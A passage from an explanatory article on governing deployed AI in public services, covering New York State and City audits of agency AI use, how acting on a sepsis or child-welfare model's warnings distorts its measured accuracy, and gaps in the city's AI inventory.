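Being able to suspend the chatbot matters because a proper repair can take months. Vadlamani and colleagues note that time pressure after launch rules out retraining the whole model. A hospital that can't switch the chatbot off would have to keep using it with a known fault until the repair was ready.

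Many public bodies do much less than this. In 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the use of AI at four state agencies, and Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* reports that none had done periodic reviews or audits of its AI. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that the state's agencies were using AI for purposes from prison surveillance to elder care. They relied on a brief state policy that lacked clear guidance or means of enforcement.

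### When a successful warning looks wrong

Monitoring a model in use can mislead because staff act on its warnings, which they don't do in a silent test. Suppose a sepsis model flags 1,000 patients and correctly gives each a 20% risk. Without early treatment, 200 would develop sepsis. Staff treat the flagged patients promptly and prevent 120 of those cases, leaving 80. The records then show an 8% sepsis rate, which makes the model's correct 20% prediction look too high.

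A team that took those records at face value might raise the threshold or retrain the model on them. The retrained model would rate such patients as low risk and stop warning about them, and they would again develop sepsis.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. New York's child-welfare agency uses its model to choose about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year for an extra quality review. The model predicts whether an allegation of physical or sexual abuse will be substantiated within 24 months. The prediction looks wrong if the review leads staff to protect a child, and better than it was if the review uncovers abuse that nobody would otherwise have recorded. The agency limits one source of bias by hiding the scores from the reviewers and investigators.

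An auditor can partly separate the model's accuracy from the effect of the review. If the agency ranked a year's cases in one list, those just below 3,000th place would be almost as risky as those just above it but would get no extra review. Comparing outcomes in the two groups would show whether the review changes what happens. The agency could also choose at random which borderline cases to review, without doing fewer reviews, because it can't review them all anyway. Neither method shows what would happen to the children at greatest risk if nobody intervened, and it would be wrong to withhold help from them to find out.

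Another problem is that the outcome covers 24 months, so nobody can fully score a prediction until two years after it is made. The investigations used to test the updated model ended in November 2022 and covered the same years as the training data, so the test provides little evidence about how the model performs under current policies.

### Knowing which systems exist

The public can raise these questions about the child-welfare model because New York City lists it. A local law requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools each year. For 2025, 19 of 58 agencies reported a total of 86 tools, up from 55 tools the year before. The other 39 reported none.

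Some of those 39 may really have none. But the State Comptroller found in a follow-up audit, published on 27 August 2026, that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* explains that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, and that some risk assessments are voluntary. Smart Cities Dive adds that agencies did not report their AI use clearly and still disagreed about what counts as AI. The city had not finished its procedures for approving tools or for monitoring their accuracy and bias. It had partly carried out each of the three recommendations from the Comptroller's 2023 audit.

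An organisation needs a complete list of its AI systems to know what to re-audit. If a developer announced that one of its models gives dangerous advice, a city would need to find every agency that uses the model, including those that bought it inside another company's product. If the city's list were incomplete, it could check every tool on the list and wrongly conclude that it had dealt with the problem.

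The list also leaves out some AI by design. A tool counts only if it analyses data with AI or similar methods, helps make decisions, and materially affects the public. Software that an agency considers a minor office aid may not appear, even if staff later use it for decisions about people's benefits.

A more useful inventory would list each system's owner, developer, model version, purpose and affected population. It would also give the date of the last audit, what would trigger the next one and who can suspend the system. The city's entries already include the date of first use, the vendor and whether the agency updated the tool that year. The entry for the child-welfare model gives the number of test cases but not the model's accuracy.

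The city's spokesperson pointed to the record number of tools in the latest list. New laws also require an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which was due by June 2026 and will assess agencies' tools and handle complaints from the public. The city has budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work when Route Fifty published its report.

That office could measure how complete the list is by searching purchase records and interviewing staff without looking at the list first. If it found 50 tools that meet the city's definition, and 40 of them were among the 86 already listed, the list would cover about 80% of the tools, which implies a total of roughly 108. The true number would probably be higher, since tools that agencies forgot to report may also be hard for an outsider to find.
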